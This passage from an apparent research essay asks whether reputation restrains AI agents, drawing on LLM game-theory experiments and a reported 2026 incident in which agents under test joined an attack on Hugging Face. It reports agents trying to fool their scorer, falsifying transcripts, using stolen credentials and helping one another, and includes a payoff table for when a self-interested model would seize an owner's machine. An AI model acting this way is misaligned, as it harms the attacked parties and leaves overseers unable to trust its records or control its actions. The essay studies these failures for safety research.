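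Models' choices in these games can also depend on factors unrelated to incentives, such as language. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as a repeated prisoner's dilemma went on, which could be a response to the prospect of future rounds. But in some versions of the game, GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models played users, developers and regulators of AI, and repeating the game for ten rounds changed GPT-4o's choices more than Mistral Large's.

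### An experiment on taking

In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, an investor hands over some of its money, the experimenters multiply it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Gossip raised the agents' earnings in this game too. The receiver can keep everything, but only because the investor chose to hand the money over, while an owner whose land an AI could seize has no such choice. The agents also start with equal resources, so the experiment can't show how a much stronger party would behave.

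A closer test would give a model the role of a company that trades with ten owners and earns 1 point per round from each. The company can seize one owner's machine, which then earns it 4 points per round for the rest of the game. The other nine keep their goods out of reach. They follow a script that makes them stop trading from the next round if they learn of a seizure, and the victim always stops. A patient model that cared only about its points should then behave as follows:

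| Version of the game | What the model should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The other owners never find out | Take the machine at once | It gains 4 per round and loses 1 |
| They find out, and the game has no known end | Leave it alone | It would gain 4 per round and lose 10 |
| They find out, and the game lasts 20 rounds | Take it in the last round | There is no later trade to lose |
| They find out, but the machine earns 12 per round | Take it at once | It gains 12 per round and loses 10 |

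A model that left the machine alone in all four versions would have a reason other than reputation, such as training that discourages theft. The experimenters could also describe the victim as a human company and the other nine owners as AIs, without saying how the nine would react. If the model then took the machine more often than when all ten owners were human, it probably expected AIs not to care what happens to humans. The experimenters would have to tell the model who could find out about a seizure, but avoid mentioning reputation.

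### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, and that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

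Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Many agents couldn't complete their tasks in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

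Wijk and colleagues list no motive for joining the attack that involves reputation, and they don't report any agent worrying that outsiders would trust it less afterwards. But concern for reputation wasn't among the twelve kinds of behaviour they searched the transcripts for, which included deceiving humans and helping peers. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. We therefore can't tell from their report whether the agents considered damage to their reputation. The agents had little reason to, since each would stop running once it submitted its answer and had no future business with Hugging Face to protect.

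The agents did respond to one observer, the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts and fail them for using a forbidden method. Instead of giving up the method, many tried to falsify the record. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to insert false commands or results, though only in small tests. In their written reasoning about this, they discussed fooling the scorer, not people. An AI that can change what observers see may find that easier than behaving well.

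The agents had rules among themselves about who controlled shared files and tools. In one case, a file disappeared and its "owner" didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but no permission to replace the file, so it announced a countdown and replaced it only when nobody objected. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of AIs that respect one another's claims while taking from humans. However, some of the agents ignored the rules. About 95% of all the agents were also copies of one model, and they were mostly working towards the same end, so they were closer to one AI than to several rivals.

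### Whose reputation is at stake?

If an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems, it isn't obvious whom the company should stop trusting. The agent may stop running within days, and the developer will probably soon replace any other copies of the model with a new version. The developer has the most to lose because it keeps its name, money and contracts. It can respond by retraining the model, so its concern for its reputation can influence how the model behaves even if reputation plays no part in the model's reasoning. That influence protects people only while developers can still correct their models.

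In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the instructions gave each agent a name, a memory of earlier rounds and a stock of points, but these lasted only until the game ended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face created some of these things for themselves. They chose names, and one left notes for another agent with the same task. That agent called it "my predecessor". After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. Names, notes and keys are roughly what a reputation needs, but they are of little use to an agent that owns nothing and will soon stop running.

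One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It tried to put this off, but after another agent urged it to keep its promise, it wrote "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently decided to go ahead. Reputation is a poor explanation, because the agent would have had little time to benefit from a good one. Training is another possible explanation, since a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some situations.

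A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honour and remember it. Honouring that agent would give later agents a reason to refuse only if they cared how people remembered earlier copies. A developer could perhaps train them to care. Without that training, an agent might have no more reason to protect an earlier copy's good name than a stranger's.

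Models sometimes behave differently when they think someone is testing them. They may care about being observed, but training may also have taught them that certain answers score well in situations that look like tests, or they may treat an artificial scenario as fiction. The observer in a test is usually the developer, who can retrain or withdraw the model. An AI that behaves well for fear of retraining may not care whether a supplier stops selling to it.

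Future AIs may have lasting memories, money of their own and names that people know for years. They would then have more to lose from a bad reputation than the agents in these studies. But if Zhu and colleagues are right that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely, more capable AIs may also be less likely than GPT-4o mini to cooperate when it doesn't benefit them.
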